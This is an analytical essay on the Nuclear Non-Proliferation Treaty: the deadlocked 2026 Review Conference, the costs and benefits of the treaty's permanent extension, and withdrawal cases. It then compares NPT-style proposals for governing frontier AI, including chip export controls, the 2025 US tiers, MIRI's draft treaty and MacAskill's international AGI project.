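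The United States said it had been ready to accept the last version and accused Iran of holding the members "hostage". It proposed adopting the paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision, and Japan supported the idea. The proposal failed because China objected to separating one part of the package and Russia also refused. Iran's delegate said the United States, Britain and France were manifestly violating the treaty by refusing to eliminate their arsenals.

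### Was Iran the reason?

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, groups the 2026 Review Conference with those of 2015 and 2022, each of which deadlocked over a single regional issue, and concludes that Review Conferences should not focus on such issues. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) agrees that the Iran conflict was the main cause but finds this failure different from the one in 2022. Only Russia held up agreement then, whereas in 2026 several governments were prepared to, and the disputes over North Korea and Zaporizhzhia could have blocked the text even without the Iran conflict.

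In *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, Wan (2026) is more sceptical of the official explanation. Wan, who directs SIPRI's programme on weapons of mass destruction, thinks that attention to Iran obscured how modest the draft was, and that the treaty could simply "fade into irrelevance". Elbahtimy saw widespread indifference even among the treaty's traditional supporters.

The drafts support this last view. Without paragraph 15, on Iran, the conference might well have adopted a document, since the United States was prepared to accept the rest and the other objections had mostly led to deletions. But the document would have committed the nuclear-weapon states to less on disarmament than they had accepted in 2000 and 2010, so it would have done little for the 1995 promises.

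Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, reminded the members that their legal obligations continued regardless, and warned the nuclear-weapon states that it was "simply wrong" to expect others to keep theirs if disarmament stopped. *A Broken Bargain?*, published by the British think tank BASIC, similarly complains that Iran and North Korea face pressure while the arsenals of the five nuclear-weapon states go unrestrained. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 25 November 2026) found the members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. Their next preparatory meeting is in Vienna in 2028, and the next Review Conference is in 2031.

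## What permanence gained and cost the non-nuclear-weapon states

Writers on the treaty still disagree about whether the non-nuclear-weapon states were right to let it become permanent. Critics think these states gave up the only vote they could use to press the nuclear powers. The Japan Times' *NPT facing uncertain future* (2000) called permanence "the equivalent of a blank check" and expected it to be the treaty's undoing. Joelien Pretorius and Tom Sauer make the fullest version of the argument in *When is it legitimate to abandon the NPT?* (2022). They point out that the treaty has no deadline for disarmament, and argue that once it had no end date either, the nuclear-weapon states were under no immediate pressure to disarm.

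Defenders of permanence answer that it protected the non-nuclear-weapon states from each other and removed an end date that governments might have prepared for. In *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* (2025), published by the Russian research institute PIR Center, one specialist says a fixed term would have been "a death sentence for the treaty". That is true of a single fixed term but not of rolling extension, which was the main rival proposal in 1995 and is the fairer comparison.

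### What the treaty prevented

Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Kennedy feared 15 to 25 by the 1970s, and defenders of the treaty often credit it with the difference. Sauer rejects that comparison in *Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024), a debate about Rebecca Davis Gibbons's book on American non-proliferation policy. He suspects that Kennedy may have exaggerated for domestic reasons. He instead counts five or six states that had the bomb before the treaty and four or five more that have built it since. Gibbons replies that more than 30 states pursued nuclear weapons to some degree and only nine have them. Her count is more useful because it covers what governments did, but it does not explain why more than 20 of them stopped.

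Many non-nuclear-weapon states had reasons to give up their nuclear ambitions that did not depend on the treaty. Writing in Asterisk, Robichaud lists American and Soviet protection for allies that did so, export controls, and the threat of sanctions or force. He thinks a general norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered more than any of these, and the treaty helped to create that norm. Gibbons gives most credit to the United States, which used persuasion, rewards and sometimes threats to get governments to join. Sauer objects that Washington was unable or unwilling to stop most of the programmes that succeeded, including Israel's and Pakistan's, though he accepts that it held back South Korea and Taiwan. New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* also suggests that other factors slowed the spread of nuclear weapons more than the treaty did.

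Researchers have used statistics to try to isolate the treaty's effect on proliferation. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, covers 13 studies. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. All such studies are hard to interpret because governments choose whether to join. Some signed because they had never wanted the bomb, and the treaty changed nothing for them. Others joined reluctantly and were then constrained by inspections, or inherited the commitment from an earlier government and regretted it. Researchers cannot tell these members apart, because every government has a reason to say that it never wanted the bomb.

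Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, then compared members with non-members that were similar on that and other measures. The estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. A factor missing from their model would need to have quite a large effect to reverse that result. But the most important missing factor is a government's private wish for the bomb, so the treaty's true effect could be much smaller. Countries have also built the bomb so rarely that reclassifying a few cases can change the findings.

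Particular cases also suggest that the treaty had an effect. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* argues that inspections made cheating riskier and gave other governments information they could act on. Inspectors uncovered much of what is known about the North Korean and Iranian programmes, but they also missed a great deal. Iraq may have been less than a year from its first test when the 1991 war stopped it, and the IAEA largely overlooked a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. The treaty probably made the bomb harder to acquire, but nobody can say how many states it stopped.

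### What permanence itself added

Little of this record resulted from the 1995 extension. Canada, Sweden, Australia and most of the other countries on the 1960s lists of potential nuclear states had given up the idea of a bomb long before. South Africa and three former Soviet republics had also agreed to disarm before the vote.

The main improvement in inspections came from the discoveries in Iraq. Between 1991 and 1993 the IAEA's board confirmed that inspectors should look for undeclared material as well as check what states had declared. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and about 140 states have since brought it into force. This better protects their neighbours, but the reform responded to a failure of inspection and did not need a permanent treaty.

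A rolling extension would have kept the same promises and inspectors in place until 2020, so before then permanence could make a difference only by changing what governments expected. American officials had argued in 1967 that an expiry date would encourage states to prepare for it. The years before 1995 are the closest test of that argument, because governments knew when the treaty's future would be decided but not how. There was no general rush to prepare. South Africa disarmed in those years, and Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear programmes to each other. Iraq and North Korea were cheating, but neither was waiting for the treaty to expire.

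Countries continued to hedge after the treaty became permanent. Robichaud counts about two dozen that keep some ability to build a bomb, and any member may still leave on three months' notice.

The critics' predictions were no more accurate. Before the 1995 decision, the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an American campaign group, warned that permanence would probably lead more and more states to seek the bomb and eventually get it. Only North Korea has joined the nuclear-armed states since then, and it had first announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 1993. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, but both already had the means to build them.

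### What the vote could buy

The nuclear powers' actions just before the vote are the best evidence that it gave non-nuclear governments leverage. The Acronym Institute compared these moves to pulling rabbits out of a hat. Besides the new security assurances and Britain's concession on testing, which France matched, Britain announced that it would withdraw its last free-fall nuclear bombs by the end of 1998, and four of the five powers reaffirmed their commitment to the disarmament article.

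Such leverage also had limits. Governments could do everything on the list within weeks and without giving up much, and none of it committed the two largest nuclear powers to smaller arsenals. With 25 years between votes, the pressure would also have been weak for most of the period. When the Bush administration stopped treating the disarmament steps of 2000 as a guide, a vote in 2020 would still have been 15 years away.

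Another objection is that non-nuclear governments have seldom made their own conduct depend on disarmament. Gibbons found little evidence that promises to disarm brought more states into the treaty or persuaded them to accept new duties. Scheinman (2021) calls the evidence on whether disarmament steps slow proliferation "largely inconclusive". If governments kept joining while the arsenals grew, the nuclear powers had good reason to doubt that those governments would ever vote to leave.

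Gibbons does not expect that patience to last. She thinks frustration has grown since the Cold War and that the United States is losing the power to contain it. Nicholas Miller, another contributor to the roundtable, asks why her finding should stop being true. *Durable Institution Under Fire* (Gibbons and Herzog 2022) lists four things the non-proliferation system needs: fairness, wide membership, enforcement and the ability to adapt. Egypt's case suggests how unfairness can hurt the system without anyone leaving. Egypt has refused the Additional Protocol while Israel stays outside the treaty, so Egypt's neighbours must rely on weaker inspections.

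### India's exemption

In 2008 the non-nuclear-weapon states had a chance to veto something the nuclear powers wanted, when the United States asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from its rule requiring full inspection.

It is hard to call the American deal with India a violation of Article III, as Pretorius and Sauer do, because the article requires inspection of exported material and equipment, and India accepted inspectors at the plants that would receive them. But the exemption broke the 1995 promise on exports, which many suppliers later ignored, as Kimball and Rydell observe.

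Supporters argued that the deal would put more of India's reactors under inspection. Critics replied that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, and most of its 45 members in 2008 were non-nuclear-weapon states. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand at first opposed the exemption for India, then gave way under American pressure. Any one of the three could have blocked it without endangering its own security. Ending the treaty in 2020, if it had come up for renewal then, would have taken 96 governments and put much more at risk.

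### A vote in 2020

Onderco's book *Networked Nonproliferation* calls a rolling extension "red-light" if it continues unless a majority stops it, and "green-light" if a majority must approve each new period. The Arms Control Association's *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* reports that several delegations began to take up the green-light version because it would have given them a way to press the nuclear powers.

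In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. On paper, that was enough discontented governments to end a red-light version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2020, one that continued unless a majority voted to stop it. But the same governments insisted that they still supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and voting for the ban, unlike ending that treaty, did not free their neighbours from the promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

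A vote to end the older treaty would have done so, but the loss would have varied greatly from region to region.

| Members | Other treaty banning the bomb among neighbours | What they would have lost |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America, Africa, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia and Central Asia | Regional nuclear-weapon-free zones | Mainly the promises of states outside the region |
| Middle East | None | The promises of rivals such as Iran and Saudi Arabia |
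| Japan and South Korea | None | Each other's promise, though both have American protection |
| Non-nuclear NATO members | None | Each other's promises, though the alliance protects them |

People often argue that a threat to end the treaty would not have been credible because ending it would have hurt the states making the threat. The argument is strong for the Middle East but much weaker for Latin America or southern Africa. The regional nuclear-weapon-free zones cover more than 100 states, so in theory the governments with the least to lose could have formed a majority on their own. Ending the treaty would also have hurt the United States, which in Gibbons's view cares more about the spread of nuclear weapons than many other states do.

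However, the governments best placed to threaten to end the treaty had been among the least inclined to do so. In 1995 many of the early supporters of Canada's proposal for indefinite extension came from Central America, the Caribbean, French-speaking Africa and the Pacific. American pressure influenced governments then and would have done so again, though it does not always work. In October 2020 Washington urged governments that had joined the ban treaty to withdraw, and none did. But staying in the ban treaty did them little harm, whereas ending the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have alarmed their aid donors and trading partners. It would also have ended the disarmament article, the legal basis of their complaint.

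A majority would therefore probably not have voted to end the treaty in 2020, and the nuclear powers would have known it. They would still have wanted to avoid a large protest vote, as they did in 1995, so they would most likely have made another set of promises. Some of these might have been valuable. For example, the United States and Russia extended New START only in February 2021, two days before it would have expired, and an approaching vote might have led them to do so sooner. But the members had already obtained detailed promises in 2000 and 2010 without a vote on duration, and the nuclear powers did not keep most of those promises.

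The pandemic delayed the Review Conference planned for spring 2020 until August 2022. Under a green-light system, in which the treaty needed a conference and 96 votes to continue, lawyers would have spent the delay arguing over whether it was still in force. Governments would probably have improvised a solution, but any member that wanted to be free of its promise would have had an excuse. Avoiding that risk is the clearest benefit of permanence for the non-nuclear-weapon states.

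### North Korea leaves and Iran stays

A dissatisfied government that has no vote on the treaty's duration can still threaten to withdraw. North Korea was the first to do so, in 1993. Inspectors had concluded that it had probably separated more plutonium than it reported, and they asked to visit undeclared sites. North Korea refused and gave notice of withdrawal, citing an American–South Korean military exercise and alleging that the inspectors were biased. It suspended the notice a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, and talks with the United States led to a 1994 agreement that restrained its plutonium production.

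In January 2003, after American officials confronted it with evidence of secret uranium enrichment, North Korea revived its old notice of withdrawal and said the notice had only one day left to run. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. In *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005), Bunn and Timerbaev, who had helped negotiate the treaty for opposite sides in the 1960s, thought North Korea's reasons fell short of what the withdrawal clause requires. The Security Council could have acted anyway, but China would not agree to an order.

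North Korea's case is weak evidence that permanence drives states out of the treaty, because North Korea first gave notice of withdrawal under the 25-year term and disarmament was not among its reasons. Its threat to leave won direct talks with Washington because others expected it to build a bomb if it left. A government that wants disarmament and has no interest in a bomb cannot make that threat.

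Other members responded by trying to make leaving harder. *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* (Bunn and Rhinelander, 2005) describes a German proposal to deny the right of withdrawal to a state accused of breaking the treaty. France proposed that a departing state should lose the use of nuclear equipment it had acquired as a member. The members agreed on neither proposal. Ford's *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* still treated the problem as unresolved almost two decades after North Korea left.

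Iran has threatened several times to leave the treaty but has remained a member. In January 2020 its foreign minister said Iran would leave if European governments sent its case to the Security Council. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Members of the Iranian parliament prepared a bill to leave the treaty, but Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors instead. It remained a member when UN sanctions returned that September and after the American and Israeli attacks of early 2026, and it took part in that spring's Review Conference. In the autumn the IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association, so withdrawal will probably remain an issue.

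The attacks cast some doubt on the claim that the treaty protects states that give up the bomb, because two nuclear-armed states, one of them outside the treaty, bombed inspected facilities in Iran, a member. At the 2026 conference, Iran and some other governments called the attacks a violation of international law, while many Western delegations wanted the conference to record concern about Iran's breach. Both complaints could be justified, since a state's failure to satisfy inspectors does not by itself give others a right to bomb it.

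The treaty never guaranteed that members' reactors would be safe from attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when the treaty still had an end date, so permanence did not create this weakness. But the attacks on Iran may have taught other governments a dangerous lesson, because North Korea left the treaty, built weapons and has not been attacked. The comparison is imperfect, since North Korea could devastate Seoul with ordinary artillery even without nuclear weapons. Iran's neighbours also know less about what Iran is doing than before, because inspectors are shut out of the bombed sites.

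### A court case and a treaty without the nuclear powers

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate on disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because the other six states had not accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance.

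In October 2016 the court dismissed the Marshall Islands' cases on the ground that no legal dispute had existed when they were filed. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. The Loop's *Why irreversible nuclear disarmament is a lonely pursuit for African states* argues that the court relied on technicalities to avoid the substance. The ruling left open whether Britain had broken Article VI, so another government could have complained to London first and then sued. Britain largely blocked this route in 2017 by refusing the court's jurisdiction over nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also agree to take part.

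The ban treaty got further because its supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, where a majority could start negotiations and no state had a veto. A coalition of campaign groups known as ICAN, founded in 2007, wanted governments to discuss the harm nuclear explosions do to people rather than the weapons' role in national security. Norway, Mexico and Austria then held conferences on this, each attended by 120 to 150 states. The nuclear-weapon states boycotted the first two, which made it easier for the others to talk about a ban. Pretorius and Sauer (2025), in *The elimination of nuclear weapons in the context of outlawing war*, report that when a General Assembly committee voted on whether to begin negotiations, North Korea voted in favour, India and Pakistan abstained and Israel voted against. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations.

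The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect in January 2021. It forbids all its members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and gives no group of states special rights. More than 70 states have joined, but no nuclear-armed state has, so the treaty has not removed any warheads. The United States, Britain and France said they would never join. Supporters hope the treaty will make nuclear weapons shameful over time, as earlier treaties did with landmines and cluster bombs. Onderco points out in the roundtable that the treaty's members could not agree to condemn Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine, which raises doubts about how far they will press a particular government.

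The nuclear powers said the treaty banning nuclear weapons would undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pretorius (2017) replied that the nuclear-weapon states were already eroding the Non-Proliferation Treaty themselves. No state has since left it for the ban treaty, which gives her argument limited support.

Disappointment has spread beyond the governments that lost in 1995. InDepthNews' *25 Years After the Indefinite Extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* is by a participant who sat in the hall with 111 signed declarations for permanence in case of a rebellion, and its full title describes a field of "broken promises and shattered visions". South Africa's deputy foreign minister, Botes (2025), writes in *The UN's 80-Year Struggle with Nuclear Weapons Hypocrisy* that many in the global South see the bargain as unfair. What Canada had called permanence with accountability depended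 on the Review Conferences, and Arms Control Association's *Out of the Ashes* (2026) warns that the review process "is becoming irrelevant".

### Leaving in protest

Pretorius and Sauer conclude that the non-nuclear states outside the American alliances would be justified in leaving the treaty. They do not want these states to acquire nuclear weapons. They propose that a large group with clean inspection records, already bound by the ban treaty or a regional zone, should leave together because the nuclear powers have not carried out Article VI. They argue that each year of membership helps to legitimise the five arsenals, and that a joint departure would end that support and shame the nuclear powers, which might then join the ban treaty or negotiate a new one.

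Gibbons thinks withdrawing from the treaty would not advance disarmament and would produce a world with less openness, more suspicion and probably less civil nuclear trade. Others object that the departing states would give up the only legal commitment to disarm that the five nuclear-weapon states have made to them.

Pretorius and Sauer reply that a commitment nobody carries out is worth little, and that few of the departing states would want nuclear weapons. They are probably right about those states. But they also expect a mass departure to make withdrawal easier for other states, which would help any government that wanted to leave to build nuclear weapons, as North Korea did.

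Leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty would also be difficult in practice. The standard inspection agreement with the IAEA ends when a state leaves the treaty, so each departing state would need a new one. Each would also have to justify its departure to the Security Council, whose five permanent members are the nuclear-weapon states it would be complaining about. Pretorius and Sauer concede that few governments support leaving.

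## Proposals for AI agreements that separate frontier states from others

The Non-Proliferation Treaty divided states by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Most proposals for AI would divide them by their access to the specialised chips used to train the most capable models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Software is easy to copy, but governments that control the sale of chips have considerable influence over which other states reach the frontier.

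Researchers wrote most of these proposals. The closest legal equivalent was a US export rule issued in January 2025, which sorted the world's countries into three tiers and lasted four months.

### Chips in exchange for regulation

Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) proposed certifying whole jurisdictions for how well they regulate AI. Certified countries could refuse to export specialised hardware to uncertified ones, and might have to do so to keep their own certificates.

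Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, developed a similar idea into a "Secure Chips Agreement", based on the export clause in Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An International AI Agency would set standards for regulating the largest training runs and check that governments applied them. Members would sell large quantities of the newest chips only to countries that the agency found compliant.

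To qualify, a government would have to regulate its own AI companies. It might require them to assess the risks before a large training run, report how they use their data centres and submit new models for testing. In return, it could keep buying the chips. A country that refused would lose access to new ones, which Belfield expects to hurt quickly because each generation is out of date within a few years or even months. The restrictions would barely affect the rest of the electronics trade, since fewer than one chip in 400,000 is of this kind.

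Checks would begin with six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, reporting their sales and transfers to a registry. Auditors would then make random visits, and whoever last held a missing chip would be responsible for it. Later chips could help inspectors verify their location. An inspector would send a chip a coded challenge and time the reply, which would arrive slightly too late if the chip had been smuggled from Europe to China.

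Unlike the upper tier of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the upper tier in this scheme is open in principle to any country that changes its rules. In practice the chip-producing countries would hold the power, and Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China, than include everyone.

Belfield accepts that critics may say the agreement divides countries unfairly, as they say of the nuclear treaty, and that large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it. Belfield replies that American export controls exist anyway, and that the agreement would at least show China how to regain access. This is a good answer for China, which the controls already shut out, but a weaker one for countries that would face a new condition on something they could buy before.

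Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies pool the largest training runs in a joint public-private project, which could create a second division between countries. If both plans went ahead, a compliant country could buy the chips but might not belong to the project that built the most capable systems.

### The American tiers of 2025

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, mainly to keep them from China. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced a rule that covered every other country as well.

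The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies, which could buy chips with few restrictions. The bottom tier consisted of countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, which remained barred from buying them. Most countries were in the middle tier, and each had a general limit for 2025 to 2027 equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common measure of AI computing power. A government could double its limit by signing an agreement with Washington to align its technology controls with American ones. Companies that met American security standards could obtain more.

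The middle tier included India, Israel, Switzerland and 17 of the European Union's 27 members. The European Commission objected publicly that the rule treated some member states differently from others. The governments in this tier had made no commitments, had no vote on the tiers and could not appeal their placement.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, partly because giving dozens of countries second-tier status would harm relations with them. Non-nuclear governments had made the same complaint about unequal status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades.

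The withdrawal left the older controls in place, under which exporters need a licence for many destinations. Washington has since dealt with governments and companies case by case. In November 2025 it allowed state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older model, and began to consider applications individually. The United States no longer publishes a ranking of countries, but it still decides who may buy and can change its decisions without consulting those countries.

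In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang called for a world organisation for cooperation on AI and warned that the technology could end up limited to a few countries and companies. Non-aligned states gave a similar warning about nuclear energy, but China has frontier AI companies and would be in the upper tier of almost any agreement.

### A club of leading powers

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, describe an arrangement they call "NPT+", in which the leading powers would keep advanced AI, agree not to spread it, and follow norms on how they use it. They compare it with professional self-regulation, national standards, verified limits on everyone, and a single international monopoly. For powerful technologies with military uses, they find that NPT+ is the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent.

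Under NPT+, states outside the club would forgo the most advanced AI and the means to build it. They would receive some of its economic benefits, for example by using models over the internet without possessing them. Officials would mostly check trade, because they can follow chips across borders more easily than they can inspect the work of foreign laboratories. The great powers would also not have to open their own laboratories to each other.

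This light inspection makes the idea attractive to the great powers but also limits what it can achieve. The scheme would suit a technology whose dangers level off. Once the superpowers could each survive an attack and strike back, another thousand warheads added little, so they could accept limits. If each improvement in AI keeps offering a large advantage, club members would keep racing each other, and excluding everyone else would not make the race safe.

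Compensation also has a weakness, because it works only if the club can share the benefits without handing over the dangerous part. If ordinary industries came to need the same chips that train dangerous models, countries would lose a great deal by staying outside the club. Emery-Xu and colleagues also accept that the proposal would divide the world into states with the technology and states without it. They suggest that non-proliferation may be the necessary foundation for governing AI, but conclude that it is "too soon to tell" whether it is more feasible than verified limits or a monopoly.

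*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is less sympathetic to the countries outside. It was written by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people at almost everything. Its approach to the great powers relies on threats. A state that tried to build such a system alone should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, first by hacking and, as a last resort, by attacking data centres.

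The strategy for terrorists and "rogue" states is to deny them advanced AI. It calls for governments to treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer of each chip, inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records, and cameras in data centres would show if anybody moved them. Chips could shut themselves down if they were moved to a prohibited country. Governments would also agree to prohibit releasing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any system with an expert's knowledge of viruses.

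The authors expect China to guard its own chips out of self-interest, the same motive that led the United States to help Russia secure its nuclear material after 1991. This is plausible when the aim is to keep chips from terrorists, since an engineered epidemic would harm both countries. It is less convincing for chips bound for a government that the United States calls rogue and China regards as a partner.

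A medium-sized country would struggle to see where it fits in this strategy. The strategy refers to "responsible states" and "rogue actors" but gives no test for telling them apart. Its non-proliferation chapter offers nothing to countries that go without the technology, whereas the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty includes compensation for states that forgo nuclear weapons. "Negotiated benefit-sharing" appears only in the conclusion, as part of a later stage in which the powers develop superintelligence slowly and under joint supervision.

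### A ban that two governments would run

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, believes that a superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, so its draft treaty would restrict the frontier states as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty, which would ban members from training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for any run above 10²². Developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), so the United States and China would give up more than anyone else.

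The two tiers appear in how the agreement is run. An Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, sets policy and the budget, appoints the head of the technical body that carries out inspections, and can veto that body's decisions. The council acts by consensus, so either government can block the other. More members may join, and the authors expect governments to bargain over who does, but according to the summary, the council might never grow beyond two.

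Under MIRI's draft, other members may recommend amendments, which the council "is not obligated to adopt". An amendment takes effect for all members when the two governments agree on it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its non-nuclear members more protection, because its amendments bind only the states that ratify them. MIRI's draft invites all members to a review conference every three years but gives the conference no power over the council.

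Scher and colleagues defend this concentration of control by citing the need to act quickly. Better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by about a factor of three every year. After three years, a training run at the legal limit could achieve what would take about 27 times as much computing today, unless the limit were lowered. The head of the technical body could therefore tighten the limits at once for 30 days, and the council would decide whether to keep the change. The need for speed is a strong reason to let a small body adjust the limits, but a weaker reason to give two governments sole control over the rest of the treaty.

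In return, members could keep existing AI systems and go on using chips under supervision, and they would have some assurance that nobody was secretly building a superintelligence. States that stayed out could not own or operate the chips that such a project would need. Any state that tried to build a superintelligence, member or not, could face sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, a military strike on its data centres.

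The inspections would be far more intrusive than nuclear inspections, and the upper tier would have to accept them too. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve monitored training runs. Whistleblowers would have protected channels for reporting violations, and members could request inspections at short notice. However, the council would have to approve those requests by consensus, so either government appears able to block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by expecting the two countries' intelligence services to watch each other.

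### MacAskill's international project

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a note published by Forethought in January 2026, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes that a group of democracies build artificial general intelligence together. He defines this as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. An appendix sets out the proposed treaty in plain English. MacAskill describes the note as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong, but it is the most specific of these proposals about money and votes.

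Five of the nine proposed founding members (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to making chips. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out to make it easier for China to join later. He admits that the group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one country from making every decision. Other governments, and companies worth more than a trillion dollars, could buy shares. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work.

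Members would need the project's permission to train models with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit. They would also accept oversight to ensure that models trained outside the project could not do much of the work of AI research. They would receive profits in proportion to their investment, a say in decisions, and the right to buy advanced chips.

Countries that did not join could still be "in good standing" if they kept below the limit and made no cyber attacks or other aggressive moves against members. They would receive:

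- a share of the profits;
- paid access to models that the project chose to open up, and the right to trade in products made with AI;
- a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty;
- a fair share of any resources that AI made newly valuable.

The promise about sovereignty resembles the security assurance that non-aligned states wanted in the Non-Proliferation Treaty but never got. The right to buy advanced chips is not on this list, because the draft gives that right only to members. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

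The draft gives little detail on how anyone would check compliance. A country must "verifiably" have stayed below the limit, but the draft creates no inspectorate. The project would decide which countries were in good standing, so a country's competitors could vote to take away its benefits.

MacAskill pays more attention to restraining the United States. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and unlocking them would require two thirds of the founders (six of nine). MacAskill's description of the plan includes the switches and the divided weights, but the treaty text does not.

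### Who could outvote whom

Voting power would be proportional to share ownership. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the eight other founders 15 per cent between them. The draft reserves 10 per cent for countries in good standing and offers the remaining 23 per cent for sale in stages. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone.

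Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. These decisions include when to release a model, what values to train into it, whether a country is in good standing, and any change to the treaty. The nine founders together have 67 per cent, about a third of a percentage point more than they need. If the eight smaller founders had equal holdings, each would have just under 1.9 per cent. Losing any one of them would leave the group with about 65 per cent, and the United States would have to find the missing votes among the buyers or the countries in good standing.

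Opponents of an American proposal would need more than a third of the votes to block it. The eight other founders and all the countries in good standing together have only 25 per cent, so they would need the votes of some of the buyers. The other members could never pass a proposal that the United States opposed, because they have at most 48 per cent.

As a further safeguard, MacAskill's summary of the plan requires two thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision, so the United States would have to win over five of the other eight. The treaty text leaves this rule out, and the omission matters more than any of the percentages.

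The text is also unclear about which shares carry votes. Companies may buy shares but may not vote with them, and shares that nobody has bought yet presumably have no votes either. The 10 per cent for countries in good standing may also lack votes, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and these countries are not members. The table shows how much this matters if the treaty text applies and only voting shares count towards the total.

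| Shares that carry votes | United States | All nine founders | Could the United States pass a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52% | 67% | No |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 74.4% | No |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | 87.0% | Yes |
| The founders' shares only | 77.6% | 100% | Yes |

The United States alone has two thirds of the votes once 22 per cent of the shares have no vote. This would be true on the first day, before the project had sold anything, and even if companies later bought nearly all of the shares on offer. A simple remedy would be to require two thirds of all shares instead of two thirds of the votes.

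Countries in good standing would have very little weight. Half of their 10 per cent is divided equally among them and half by population. If 180 countries with 7.4 billion people qualified, a country of 50 million would hold about 0.06 per cent. A seat on the project's board requires more than 1 per cent of the investment, so the country would have to invest money to get one.

### How long the terms would last

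MacAskill's is the only one of these proposals with a date by which governments must replace its terms.

| Proposal | Stated duration | Who could change or end it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | None, though a country can regain access by complying | The participating states | Restrictions continue |
| US export tiers | None | The United States alone, which withdrew them | Restrictions would have continued |
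| *Superintelligence Strategy* | "Not a permanent solution", but no date | Each exporting government | Restrictions continue |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | Unlimited | The United States and China together | The ban continues |
| Forethought's draft treaty | Interim, with a deadline | Two thirds of the votes, including the American ones | Not stated |

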